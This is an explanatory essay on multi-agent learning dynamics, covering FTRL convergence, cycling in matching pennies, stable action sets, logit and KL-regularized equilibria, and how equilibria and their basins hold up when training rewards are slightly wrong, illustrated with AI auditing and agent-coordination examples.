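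The example proves that a convergence theorem covering every regularizer cannot simply drop the robustness requirement. It does not prove that every non-robust equilibrium fails to attract learning under some regularizer, and it shows that one non-robust equilibrium attracts every run with a different regularizer. Lotidis and colleagues call robustness "essentially necessary" for robust convergence, but their only evidence about non-robust equilibria on the boundary is this one-player game. A general converse is known only for finite games, where it follows from an equivalence that Giannou and colleagues proved. In a continuous game, a developer who sees training converge to the same point in run after run therefore cannot infer that the point is a robust equilibrium.

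## Mixed equilibria, cycles and stable sets of actions

Strict equilibria do not help a designer who wants agents to behave randomly. For example, an AI auditor that can check only one of two logs should choose unpredictably, because another agent could otherwise falsify the log it never checks. This is a game of matching pennies, in which the auditor wants to match the agent's choice and the agent wants to avoid a match. In the only equilibrium, both choose each log half the time, but learning agents usually do not settle there. Some other games also have no strict equilibrium where agents could settle, though it can still be possible to predict which actions they will stop using.

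### Cycling in matching pennies

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the row and column players show heads. Heads earns the row player $4q - 2$ more than tails, and earns the column player $4p - 2$ less. Under multiplicative weights in continuous time,

$$\dot p = p(1-p)(4q-2), \qquad \dot q = -q(1-q)(4p-2).$$

Differentiating shows that the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ never changes, so the strategies follow a closed loop. If the row player starts at 80% heads and the column player at 50%, the column player shifts towards tails to avoid matches. When the column player reaches 20% heads, the row player is back at 50% and also moving towards tails. The row player then falls to 20% heads, the column player moves back towards heads, and the loop repeats.

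Over a full loop, each player's average strategy equals the equilibrium strategy. The row player's lead for heads over tails ends where it began, so $4q - 2$ averages zero and $q$ averages 1/2. But an auditor deployed at the end of training uses its final strategy rather than the average, and may check the first log 80% of the time.

Discrete rounds make this worse. When plotted by the players' score leads, the loops are convex curves, and each round takes a straight step along a tangent, so it ends outside the loop. With a learning rate of 1 and the same starting point, the row player's probability of playing heads is down to 4% after four rounds.

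### Noise favours pure strategies

*The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) studies continuous-time FTRL in which random shocks continually perturb every score. They prove that for steep regularizers such as entropy, each player in any finite game comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite average time, at any noise level.

In matching pennies, noise pushes play away from the equilibrium for the same reason that discrete steps do. A suitable measure of distance from the equilibrium is a convex function of the scores, so a shock that is equally likely to go either way increases that distance on average. The gap between the auditor's scores for the two logs varies randomly, and under multiplicative weights, a gap of 5 means the auditor checks the higher-scoring log more than 99% of the time.

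Cauvin and colleagues show that each player comes close to some pure strategy infinitely often, but need not stay near it and may approach a different one each time. Play can converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium, so it never converges in a game without one. In zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, play takes a finite time on average to leave any region away from the boundary and an infinite time on average to return, although individual runs can return in finite time. No smaller set of actions attracts play in these games, so the auditor keeps switching at random between favouring one log and the other.

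Noise also removes some mixed outcomes that depend on ties. In the entry deterrence game, a firm decides whether to enter a market and an incumbent decides whether to fight. If the firm stays out, the incumbent's choice makes no difference, so learning can stop at any mixture in which the incumbent would fight often enough to deter entry. Without noise, about half of the starting points lead to such outcomes, but with noise none can.

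### When play stays near an equilibrium

In some continuous games, noisy learning stays near the equilibrium even though it does not converge. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Learning under Uncertainty*, call a game strongly monotone if, for some $\mu > 0$ and all profiles $x$ and $x'$,

$$\langle v(x') - v(x),\, x' - x \rangle \le -\mu \|x' - x\|^2,$$

where $v$ collects the players' payoff gradients. In a null-monotone game the left-hand side is always zero.

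Two small zero-sum games illustrate the difference. In both, each player chooses any real number, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose zero. In the null-monotone game, the first player receives $-x_1x_2$. Gradient learning without noise circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. With noise of size $\sigma$, the average squared distance grows by $2\sigma^2$ per unit of time. If $\sigma = 0.1$ and play starts at distance 1, the average squared distance is 3 after 100 units of time.

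In the strongly monotone game, the first player receives $x_2^2/2 - x_1^2/2$. Each player's payoff now peaks when its own action is zero, which pulls the action back toward zero. With noise, the average squared distance from equilibrium settles at $\sigma^2$. If play starts at distance 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, it takes at most 16 units of time on average to come within 0.2 of the equilibrium. Play may later leave that range, but it always returns.

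A mixed equilibrium of a finite game lacks this protection. A player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so the gradient with respect to those probabilities does not change when only that player changes its strategy. The left-hand side of the condition is therefore zero for any two profiles that differ only in one player's strategy, so no finite game in which some player has at least two actions is strongly monotone.

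Shrinking the learning rate changes both results. In the strongly monotone game, with discrete rounds and a rate of $1/t$, each player's action is the average of the noise so far. If the noise has size 1, the typical error in each action after 10,000 rounds is 0.01. With a constant rate of 0.1, the typical error stays at about 0.23. Shrinking the rate also slows learning, as it does near a strict equilibrium.

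In the null-monotone game, each noiseless round multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1 + \gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. At a constant rate of 0.1, the squared distance grows by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 rounds. With a rate of $1/t$, the factor stays below 3.7 however long training lasts, but play never gets closer to the equilibrium.

### Sets of actions that learning does not leave

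A designer may not need to know exactly where play goes, as long as it avoids certain actions. Suppose each player in matching pennies can also hide the coin. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Heads | Tails | Hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, −2 |
| **Hide** | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A set of action profiles is closed under better replies if any player who leaves it by changing only their own action does strictly worse. The four combinations of heads and tails form such a set, because a player who switches to hiding gets −2 instead of 1 or −1. A single profile is closed exactly when it is a strict equilibrium, and the profile in which both players hide is one. In ordinary matching pennies, the loser always gains by switching, and these switches lead through all four combinations, so no smaller set is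 closed.

If the other player hides with probability $r$, heads and tails each earn at least $1 - 2r$ more per round than hiding does. Under multiplicative weights, two players who both start by hiding less than half the time will therefore hide less and less, while their choices between heads and tails never settle. If hiding represents deleting the logs, the decline in hiding may be all the designer needs.

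The set of heads and tails is a product set, meaning that each player has a list of permitted actions and every combination of them belongs to the set. Boone and Mertikopoulos state in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (2023) that a product set is closed under better replies if and only if the set of strategies that use only its actions is stable and attracting under regularized learning. The result covers agents that see only their own realised payoffs. Entropic methods approach the set at a geometric rate, and projection-based methods reach it in finitely many rounds.

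Cauvin and colleagues found that that proof does not establish convergence from a whole neighbourhood of starting points. They proved the equivalence for continuous-time learning with noise and steep regularizers. In *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (2026), Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos proved that closed product sets attract noiseless continuous-time FTRL with non-steep regularizers too.

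Abbadi and colleagues also show that closure is nearly necessary for any kind of set to be stable. If a set of strategies is stable under FTRL, no player can strictly gain by moving alone from a pure profile inside it to one outside.

### When preferences do not settle the outcome

Some requirements concern combinations of actions. For example, any of three agents may pause its monitoring for maintenance, but all three must never pause at once. The permitted combinations then do not form a product set, and closure no longer guarantees stability.

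Abbadi and colleagues prove this with a game in which player 1 chooses front or back, player 2 left or right, and player 3 top or bottom. The eight combinations are the corners of a cube. The set contains all of them except back-left-bottom. It is closed, because any player who moves alone to the excluded corner loses at least 1. Player 3's payoffs are:

| Players 1 and 2 | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
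| **Front, left** | 0 | 10 |
| **Front, right** | 0 | 0 |
| **Back, left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Back, right** | 1 | 0 |

When player 3 chooses top, players 1 and 2 face a version of matching pennies. If both randomise equally, player 3 earns $1/2$ on average from top and $5/2$ from bottom, because the payoff of 10 comes up a quarter of the time. Player 3 would choose top if it knew that the others had chosen back and left, but it has to choose based on average payoffs. It therefore shifts to bottom while the others are still randomising, and the excluded combination starts to occur. Play can leave the set in this way under every form of FTRL that Abbadi and colleagues consider, even when it starts arbitrarily close to the set.

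To guarantee stability they add a condition on the sizes of the payoffs. For a combination $b$ inside the set and a combination $a$ outside it, the payoff flux is

$$\Phi(b, a) = \sum_i \left[ u_i(a_i; b_{-i}) - u_i(b) \right].$$

The flux is the sum of what each player would gain by switching alone to its part of $a$. The set is resilient to aggregate deviations if the flux is zero or negative for every such pair, and strictly resilient if it is always negative.

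Under the replicator dynamics, the flux is a growth rate. If $x_a$ is the probability of combination $a$, then

$$\dot x_a = x_a \Phi(x, a),$$

where $\Phi(x,a)$ is the same sum evaluated at the current mixed strategies. When players 1 and 2 randomise equally and player 3 is almost always at top, the flux towards back-left-bottom is about 2, so the probability of that combination doubles roughly every 0.35 units of time.

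Abbadi and colleagues prove that a strictly resilient set attracts FTRL with steep regularizers. A set that is resilient and closed attracts the replicator dynamics even if some fluxes are zero. The cube game fails the resilience test at front-left-top, where player 3 would gain 10 by switching to bottom and player 1 would lose 1 by switching to back, giving a flux of 9. Changing the 10 to 1 would not alter any player's preference between its two actions at any corner of the cube, but no flux towards the excluded combination would then be positive, and the set would attract the replicator dynamics.

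Abbadi and colleagues also present four games with the same preferences that differ in a single payoff. From one game to the next, the dynamics become more complicated, and play converges to different sets of actions. They connect these results to preference learning and to reward specification for AI safety, where a designer may have to turn an intended ranking into numbers. They warn that different numbers for the same ranking can lead to drastically different long-run outcomes. In the cube game, a reward model could rank every pair of outcomes correctly and still assign 10 where the designer meant 1.

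Product sets that pass the resilience test attract learning, but so do some closed product sets that fail it. The test also requires the full payoff table, which doubles in size with each additional two-action agent.

### Which sets survive payoff errors

A set of actions that is closed under better replies survives small payoff errors for the same reason that a strict equilibrium does. If any player who unilaterally switches to an action outside the set loses at least $m$, the set stays closed under every error below $m/2$. In the game with hidden coins, the smallest such loss is 1, so the set of heads and tails stays closed under every error below 0.5. Errors can change how often players choose each action within the set.

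Strict resilience also survives payoff errors, but only smaller ones. The flux is the sum of one payoff difference per player, so an error of $\delta$ in each payoff can change it by up to $2n\delta$ for $n$ players. If every flux in a three-player game is −1 or lower, the set stays strictly resilient under errors below $1/6$.

If some flux is exactly zero, an arbitrarily small error can make it positive. In Jordan's matching pennies, three players stand in a circle, and each wins 1 by differing from the next player and loses 1 by matching. The six combinations in which the players do not all choose the same action form a closed set. Suppose one player differs from the other two, and those two both switch to match it. One of them would gain 2 by switching alone and the other would lose 2, so the flux is zero. A tiny bonus for the action they switch to makes the flux positive, and the set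 is then no longer resilient.

The set can survive such an error for another reason. Abbadi and colleagues cite a result by Biggar and Papadimitriou that a closed cycle of combinations attracts the replicator dynamics if exactly one profitable switch leads out of each combination. This result depends only on preferences, which stay the same in Jordan's game under every error below 1. Resilience guarantees stability, but losing it does not prove that the set is unstable.

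### Mixed equilibria that players can learn

Some mixed equilibria do attract players who use a different learning rule. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, study players who move a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a smoothed best response in each round:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,x_t + \eta\,\Phi^\beta(x_t).$$

With an entropic regularizer, $\Phi^\beta$ is the softmax of the current payoffs divided by $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ brings it closer to an exact best response. In matching pennies with $\beta = 0.1$, linearising the rule shows that it converges to the mixed equilibrium if $\eta$ is below about 0.02. The distance to the equilibrium halves roughly every 140 rounds at $\eta = 0.01$, while play spirals away from it at $\eta = 0.05$.

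This rule can converge where FTRL does not because it discards a fraction of the old strategy in every round, which pulls the strategies back towards a mixed equilibrium. FTRL lacks this pull because it weighs old payoffs as heavily as new ones. The result of So and Ma is consistent with the theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell because the rule converges only in some games, and generally to a smoothed equilibrium near the Nash equilibrium. The analysis assumes that players observe each other's strategies exactly, whereas Cauvin and colleagues study persistent noise.

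So and Ma use uniform stability, a weaker condition than asymptotic stability, to identify the mixed equilibria that players can learn. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which the players' payoff slopes change with the strategies. Each learning rule rescales these slopes in its own way, represented by a matrix $H$ with a separate positive-definite block for each player. An equilibrium is uniformly stable if the eigenvalues of $H^{-1}J$ are purely imaginary for every such $H$.

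Play moves away from the equilibrium in some direction if an eigenvalue has a positive real part, and circles if the eigenvalues are purely imaginary. *The Invisible Hand of Stability* (So, 2026) points out that the eigenvalues at a mixed equilibrium add up to zero, as in Hart and Mas-Colell's example, so circling is the most stable behaviour possible before any smoothing. When $H$ is the identity matrix, the eigenvalues are $\pm 4i$ in matching pennies and $\pm 4$ in the stag hunt, so the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium is unstable.

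So and Ma prove that smoothed learning can approximate a mixed equilibrium as closely as desired if the equilibrium and all the profiles around it satisfy this eigenvalue condition and $\eta$ is small enough for the chosen $\beta$. Getting twice as close takes about four times as many rounds. If the equilibrium itself fails the condition, some regularizers make nearby smoothed equilibria unstable at every $\eta$ once $\beta$ is small enough.

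They also prove that an equilibrium of the first kind is collectively rational in the limited sense that no small joint change of strategies makes every player better off. In matching pennies, no change can help both players, because whatever one gains the other loses. But in the stag hunt, both players can gain by moving away from the mixed equilibrium together. Strict equilibria are not guaranteed to be collectively rational either, as the one where both players hunt hare shows.

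Payoff terms that depend only on the other players' actions do not affect the guarantee. Suppose each player in matching pennies also gets 5 points whenever the other shows heads. The mixed equilibrium and its stability do not change, and each player averages 2.5 points there. But if both always showed heads, one would get 6 and the other 4. A designer therefore cannot conclude that a learnable mixed equilibrium is good for the agents or anyone else.

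Uniform stability does not always survive reward errors either. In rock-paper-scissors, where the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, playing each action a third of the time is a uniformly stable equilibrium. If training uses a reward of 1.01 for a win, the equilibrium stays where it is, but two of the eigenvalues acquire a real part of 0.005, so it is no longer uniformly stable. Under the softmax rule, however, the players still converge as long as the smoothing $\beta$ is above about 0.0017 and $\eta$ is small enough.

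## Smoothed equilibria that shift slightly when rewards change

When rewards change, an exact equilibrium either stays where it is or stops being an equilibrium. Smoothed equilibria of the kind So and Ma study usually move, but with enough smoothing, a small change in rewards can move them only a short distance. A designer whose rewards are slightly wrong therefore gets a target that is only slightly wrong. In the stag hunt, however, the smoothing needed to guarantee this also removes the equilibrium where both players hunt stag.

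### Logit equilibrium

In a logit equilibrium, each player's strategy is a softmax of the average payoffs that the actions earn against the other players' strategies:

$$x_i(a) = \frac{e^{u_i(a; x_{-i})/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{u_i(b; x_{-i})/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$, which So and Ma write as $\beta$, sets how much the players randomise. They play almost uniformly at very high temperatures, and their play concentrates on the best actions as the temperature approaches zero. Logit equilibria belong to a family called quantal response equilibria, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 to model people who choose better options more often but not always.

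Each player gets the same strategy by maximising their average payoff plus $\tau$ times the entropy of their strategy. Entropy measures randomness, and with $k$ actions it ranges from 0 for a pure strategy to $\log k$ for a uniform one. Deviating from a logit equilibrium can therefore raise a player's payoff by at most $\tau \log k$, so a logit equilibrium is also an approximate equilibrium of the original game. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) proves a similar result for a class of coordination games with continuous actions.

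AI developers already use penalties of this kind. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, and RLHF usually penalises a language model for moving away from a reference model, such as the model before RLHF. The penalty is usually $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $\mu_i$ is the reference strategy, the equilibrium strategy becomes proportional to $\mu_i(a)\,e^{u_i(a; x_{-i})/\tau}$. If the reference is uniform, this reduces to the logit formula. These penalties apply in full in every round, so they move the equilibrium itself, whereas in FTRL accumulated payoffs eventually outweigh the regularizer.

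### How far the equilibrium can move

Suppose both stag hunters hunt stag with probability $p$. Stag earns $4p$ on average and hare earns 3, so in a logit equilibrium

$$p = f(p), \qquad f(p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4p-3)/\tau}}.$$

The slope of $f$ is $4f(1-f)/\tau$, which is at most $1/\tau$ because $f(1-f)$ never exceeds $1/4$. So if $\tau$ is above 1, $f$ is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the distance between any two probabilities by a factor of at least $\tau$.

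Now suppose training overpays every hare by $d$. The new response $\hat f$ differs from $f$ by at most $d/(4\tau)$, for the same reason. If $p$ and $\hat p$ are the equilibrium probabilities before and after the change, then

$$|p - \hat p| \le |f(p) - f(\hat p)| + |f(\hat p) - \hat f(\hat p)| \le \frac{|p - \hat p|}{\tau} + \frac{d}{4\tau}.$$

Solving for the difference gives

$$|p - \hat p| \le \frac{d}{4(\tau - 1)}.$$

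With $\tau = 2$ and hares overpaid by 0.5, the bound is 12.5 percentage points. The actual probability of hunting stag falls from 28.2% to 20.9%, a shift of 7.3 points. The bound is tighter at high temperatures and becomes useless as $\tau$ approaches 1:

| Temperature | Stag, intended rewards | Stag, hare overpaid by 0.5 | Shift (points) | Bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.8% | 37.8% | 3.9 | 4.2 |
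| 2 | 28.2% | 20.9% | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| 1.2 | 10.4% | 6.2% | 4.2 | 62.5 |

Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, proves a contraction theorem that extends this argument to any two-player game. Let $L$ measure how strongly a change in the players' strategies can change the payoff differences between their actions. In the stag hunt, $L = 2$. If $\tau$ is above $L/2$, the theorem implies that

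$$\|x - \hat x\| \le \frac{\|e\|}{2\tau - L},$$

where $e$ lists the errors in the actions' average payoffs. Earlier proofs treated the softmax as up to twice as sensitive to payoffs as it can be, so they required a temperature at least twice as high.

Unlike essentiality, the bound limits how far the equilibrium can shift for an error of a given size. In matching pennies with stakes of 0.1, one payoff error moved the column player's exact equilibrium from 50% heads to 33%. In the logit equilibrium at $\tau = 1$, the same error moves the column player's probability of heads by only a quarter of a percentage point and the row player's by about 2.5 points.

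### A unique equilibrium with less cooperation

If $f$ is a contraction, the equilibrium is also unique. If there were two, $f$ would have to move them closer together, but $f$ leaves every equilibrium where it is. The stag hunt therefore has only one logit equilibrium when $\tau$ is above 1, and hunters who repeatedly play the softmax of their current payoffs converge to it from any start. Two hunters who begin at 90% stag would learn to hunt stag together under FTRL, but if they play this softmax at $\tau = 2$, their probability of hunting stag drops to 57%, 41%, 34% and 30% over the next four rounds.

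This equilibrium is worse for both hunters than either strict equilibrium. At $\tau = 2$ they average 2.47 each, compared with 4 if both hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare. The condition $\tau > 1$ guarantees a unique equilibrium but is stricter than necessary, since solving the equation shows that the equilibrium is unique whenever $\tau$ is above about 0.28. Above that temperature, the hunters always choose stag less than half the time and average less than 3.

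Lower temperatures allow a cooperative equilibrium, but it withstands a smaller error in the hare reward than the exact equilibrium where both hunt stag. At $\tau = 0.2$ there is a logit equilibrium in which both hunters choose stag 99.2% of the time. It disappears if the training reward for hare is more than 0.21 too high, whereas the exact equilibrium survives until the error reaches 1 point.

Gradually lowering the temperature from a high value does not help here. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) describes a path of logit equilibria that starts at uniform play and leads to a single Nash equilibrium as the temperature falls to zero. In the stag hunt, this path ends with both players hunting hare.

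A KL penalty with a cooperative reference strategy gives a much better result. Suppose the reference strategy chooses stag 90% of the time and $\tau$ is still 2. The equilibrium is still unique, by the same contraction argument, but the hunters now choose stag 92.8% of the time and receive an average payoff of 3.66. If the reward for hares is set 0.5 too high, the probability of choosing stag falls only to 90.5%. The loss of cooperation therefore comes from pulling the hunters towards uniform play. To avoid it, designers need a reference strategy that already cooperates, and the penalty will also preserve that strategy's faults.

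How much smoothing uniqueness requires depends on the game. Two-player zero-sum games have exactly one logit equilibrium at any positive temperature. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) gives a short proof for zero-sum games on networks, which include them. If $x$ and $x'$ are both logit equilibria, taking logarithms of the softmax formula leads to

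$$\tau \sum_i \left[ \text{KL}(x_i \| x'_i) + \text{KL}(x'_i \| x_i) \right] = \sum_i \langle v_i(x) - v_i(x'),\, x_i - x'_i \rangle.$$

Here $v_i$ lists the average payoffs of player $i$'s actions. The right-hand side is a combination of the players' total payoffs, so it is zero in a zero-sum game. The divergences on the left are never negative, so they must all be zero, which means $x = x'$.

Coordination games require more smoothing to have a unique equilibrium because each agent's choice reinforces the others'. In a two-action example from Wang, each action loses value in proportion to how often players choose the other one. Uniqueness fails at exactly the temperature where the theorem stops applying, so no condition of this form can guarantee uniqueness at a lower temperature in every game.

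Adding agents may or may not raise the temperature needed for a unique equilibrium. Two papers study Q-learning, in which agents keep running estimates of each action's value and the exploration rate acts as the temperature. In simulations of large random games, *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) found that the critical exploration rate rises with the number of players, after adjusting for the size of the game. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) shows that when agents interact only with their neighbours in a network, the exploration they need depends on the network's structure rather than on the total number of agents.

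### Adding risk aversion

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, combine smoothing with risk aversion. They study Markov games, in which agents act over many steps and their actions affect what happens next. Each agent discounts payoffs that depend heavily on what the others do. One version replaces the average payoff with

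$$-\frac{1}{\rho} \log \mathbb{E}\left[ e^{-\rho u_i} \right],$$

where the average is over the other agents' actions and a larger $\rho$ means more risk aversion. With $\rho = 1$, hunting stag with a partner who turns up 90% of the time is worth 2.15 instead of the average of 3.6. A risk-averse hunter would therefore rather have the certain 3 from a hare.

Their main stability result is that an error in the estimated payoffs moves the equilibrium policy by at most a constant times that error, and the constant shrinks with more smoothing or risk aversion. They contrast this with a game in which two players get 1 each if both choose A, $\alpha$ each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Standard rules for choosing among equilibria select A if $\alpha$ is just below 1 and B if it is just above, so a tiny error can reverse both players' policies. Such reversals are a serious problem for an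 algorithm that recomputes the equilibrium from new estimates in every episode. Agents that have already settled on A, however, have no reason to switch, because both equilibria are strict.

The stability result also assumes that the smoothed equilibrium is unique. Gonzales and colleagues state that logit equilibria are unique in every finite game at every temperature, but the stag hunt at $\tau = 0.2$ is a counterexample. Smoothing gives each player a single best response to the others' strategies, but there can still be several profiles of mutual best responses. The guarantee therefore requires enough smoothing, or some other condition, to ensure uniqueness.

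Their learning algorithm estimates long-run payoffs as a weighted sum of $d$ features of the situation. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the total amount that agents could have gained by deviating, measured in smoothed and risk-adjusted payoffs, is at most of order

$$B\sqrt{K d^3 H^3}, \qquad B = H(1 + \tau \log k),$$

apart from logarithmic factors and approximation errors. (The formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a standard measure of risk.) The average gain per episode therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of possible states. Smoothing makes the bound weaker. With six actions, raising the temperature from near zero to 1 multiplies $B$ by 2.8, so the same guarantee requires about eight times as many episodes.

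One test of the algorithm was a stag hunt in which two agents move around a 9-by-9 grid, collect stags or hares, and then meet to receive payoffs. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned a team return of about 60 per episode. The most risk-averse agents learned to hunt hare and earned about 20, but they lost little when their partner sometimes took a fixed action instead of following its policy. In Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup together, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return when their partner took a fixed action 30% of the time. Agents with smoothing alone, and agents that computed Nash equilibria, kept less than 40%.

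These experiments changed the partner's behaviour, not the rewards, so they do not test stability under reward errors. They also used a single random seed. The agents with smoothing alone were about as fragile as the Nash agents when paired with unfamiliar partners, and Gonzales and colleagues conclude that risk aversion caused most of the improvement. The agents with smoothing alone also learned to hunt stag together. In a one-shot game with the same payoffs, the only logit equilibrium at temperatures of 1 or more is for both players to choose stag half the time. This suggests that the experiment used too little smoothing to guarantee a unique equilibrium.

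### Planning for the worst reward

In a robust Markov game, each agent judges a strategy by its worst payoff over a set of possible rewards or environments. In a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can improve this worst-case payoff by changing only its own strategy. A strategically robust equilibrium, by contrast, must remain an equilibrium under every nearby reward.

McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, prove that planning for the worst reward is equivalent to adding a penalty. If $\Omega_i(x)$ is the largest average loss that any reward error in the set could cause player $i$, the worst-case payoff is

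$$\hat u_i(x) - \Omega_i(x).$$

The robust equilibria are therefore exactly the equilibria of the game with this penalty, and a similar result holds for games with many steps.

The penalty depends on the shape of the set. If every payoff may be wrong by up to $\delta$, independently of the others, the worst-case average is $\delta$ lower whatever the players do, so the robust equilibria are the same as those of the training game. If only hares are uncertain, by up to 0.5, cautious hunters value a hare at 2.5, and hunting stag becomes the better choice when the partner does so more than 62.5% of the time instead of 75%. If the set limits the spectral norm of the error table, the penalty is proportional to the product of the lengths of the players' strategies. A pure strategy has length 1 and an even split between two actions has length 0.71, so randomising reduces the penalty.

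Entropy and KL penalties also correspond to sets of possible rewards, but in McMahan and colleagues' construction these sets change with the agents' own policies. A standard inequality about KL divergence gives a guarantee that is easier to interpret. If we hold the other players' strategies fixed, then for any strategy $x_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_i}[u_i] \ge \mathbb{E}_{x_i}[\hat u_i] - \tau\,\text{KL}(x_i \| \mu_i) - \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}\left[ e^{(\hat u_i - u_i)/\tau} \right].$$

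The first two terms on the right make up the penalised reward, which the agent maximises in training. The last term depends on how much the training reward exceeds the intended payoff on the reference strategy's outputs, but not on the agent's own strategy. Raising the penalised reward therefore raises a lower bound on the intended payoff.

Suppose the reward overrates one output by 5 points and scores everything else correctly, and the reference model produces that output once in a million times. At $\tau = 0.5$ the last term is 0.01, but at $\tau = 0.25$ it is 1.55. A strong enough KL penalty can thus protect against large errors on rare outputs, but this protection can weaken quickly as the temperature falls. In a game, the other agents can also make the error larger by changing their strategies.

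Worst-case planning can also make equilibria harder to compute. Two-player zero-sum games are normally easy to solve, but McMahan and colleagues prove that with uncertain rewards, even the one-step version is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. The players may fear different errors, so the payoffs they plan for may not sum to zero. If the penalty splits into a separate, well-behaved term for each player, the problem can again be solved efficiently.

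Much of the work on robust Markov games concerns errors in the model of the environment rather than in the reward. For example, *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) trains agents in one environment to perform well in the worst of a set of similar environments. Its guarantees assume the rewards are correct.

### Choosing a convention for language-model agents

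Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, propose smoothed equilibria as a target for teams of language models. They argue that such teams often fail to beat a single strong model because nothing determines how their members should work together. One agent may try to divide the task while another expects to debate and merge answers. Either convention would work if every agent followed it, but mixing them would not.

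Their solution is a logit equilibrium whose temperature can differ between agents and situations. They prove that if the smoothing outweighs the agents' influence on one another, this equilibrium is unique and a form of mirror descent converges to it at a geometric rate. This condition is of the same kind as $\tau > L/2$. They acknowledge that it can be conservative for large language models, so they use it mainly to guide design, and they measure signs of instability during training.

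They built one version that adjusts the prompts of fixed models and another that fine-tunes the models. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the first improved accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points over other prompting methods, and the second by 8.5 points over other fine-tuning methods. These gains suggest that the method is useful in practice, but they do not show that the agents reached a unique equilibrium or that a wrong reward would change their behavior only slightly.

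Uniqueness also does not guarantee a good convention, as the stag hunt shows. A team of language models could settle on a safe but mediocre way of working, such as each agent solving the whole problem alone, if the better convention works only when everyone follows it.

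## The argument from robust equilibria to training with a wrong reward

A designer with a slightly wrong reward would like to know that training on it still leads agents to the intended equilibrium. The results on survival and on learning support this conclusion if five premises hold:

1. The training reward defines a single, fixed game.
2. The target is a strategically robust equilibrium of the intended game, with margin $m$.
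3. The slopes of the agents' payoffs in the training game differ from those in the intended game by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $m$.
4. Every agent learns by FTRL with a small enough learning rate, from feedback whose errors about the training reward average to zero.
5. Training starts in the target's basin of attraction in the training game.

Training then converges to the target with high probability. This requires the reward errors to stay small and fixed, which is an empirical question for real training, and the target may still not be worth reaching. Even with a small error and a good target, the conclusion depends heavily on how the agents learn, where they start, and what counts as a strategy.

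### The margin that remains after the error

In the intended game, moving away from the target lowers the agents' payoffs at a rate of at least $m$ per unit of distance. The reward error changes that rate by at most $\varepsilon$. By the same subtraction that shows why robust equilibria survive small errors, the target is also a robust equilibrium of the training game, with a margin of at least $m - \varepsilon$. The convergence theorem of Lotidis and colleagues applies to any robust equilibrium of the game the agents are playing, so it covers the target in the training game. In a finite game where each payoff is off by up to $\delta$, the same reasoning gives a margin of at least $m - 2\delta$.

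Lotidis and colleagues do not state this corollary. They compare nearby games without any learning, and they study learning within one game.

A permanent reward error is part of the training game, so it does not violate the theorem's condition on systematic errors. In the example of the two agents that choose how much of their work to check, each has a benefit of 2, so full checking has a margin of 1. If the training reward lowers one agent's slope by 0.6 everywhere, full checking still has a margin of 0.4, and both agents still converge to it under FTRL when they start nearby.

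Training converges to the target from some neighbourhood of it as long as the error at the target is below the margin there. Errors elsewhere determine how large that neighbourhood is.

### Certifying an equilibrium of the intended game

A designer can also use the same subtraction to reason from the training game back to the intended game. If agents finish training at a profile with margin $\hat m$ in the training game, and the slopes there are off by at most $\varepsilon < \hat m$, then the profile is a robust equilibrium of the intended game with a margin of at least $\hat m - \varepsilon$. Suppose both agents have settled on full checking, the training reward gives each a slope of 0.8 there, and the designer has good evidence that neither slope is off by more than 0.3. The intended slopes are then at least 0.5, so under the intended reward neither agent would gain from checking slightly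 less.

This certificate does not depend on how the agents learned or where they started, so it is more reliable than the prediction that training will converge. It also requires evidence about only one profile and the deviations from it. Three agents with ten actions each have 1,000 combinations of actions, but only 27 deviations by a single agent from any given combination. If experts can judge all 27 directly, they can confirm the equilibrium without a theorem. The certificate is useful when they cannot but can still bound the error of the reward.

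The argument has two limits. If the measured margin is smaller than the possible error, the profile may or may not be an equilibrium of the intended game. In games with continuous actions, the certificate covers only small deviations unless payoffs are concave.

### How the basin shrinks

An equilibrium can survive a reward error even when most of the starting points that led to it no longer do. In the stag hunt, mistakenly adding 0.5 to the reward for hunting hare leaves hunting stag together a strict equilibrium. But two agents that start with the same probability of hunting stag now reach it only if that probability is above 87.5%, up from 75%. With a learning rate of 1, if both start at 80%, their probability of hunting stag falls to 75%, 64% and 41% over the next three updates, and they end up hunting hare.

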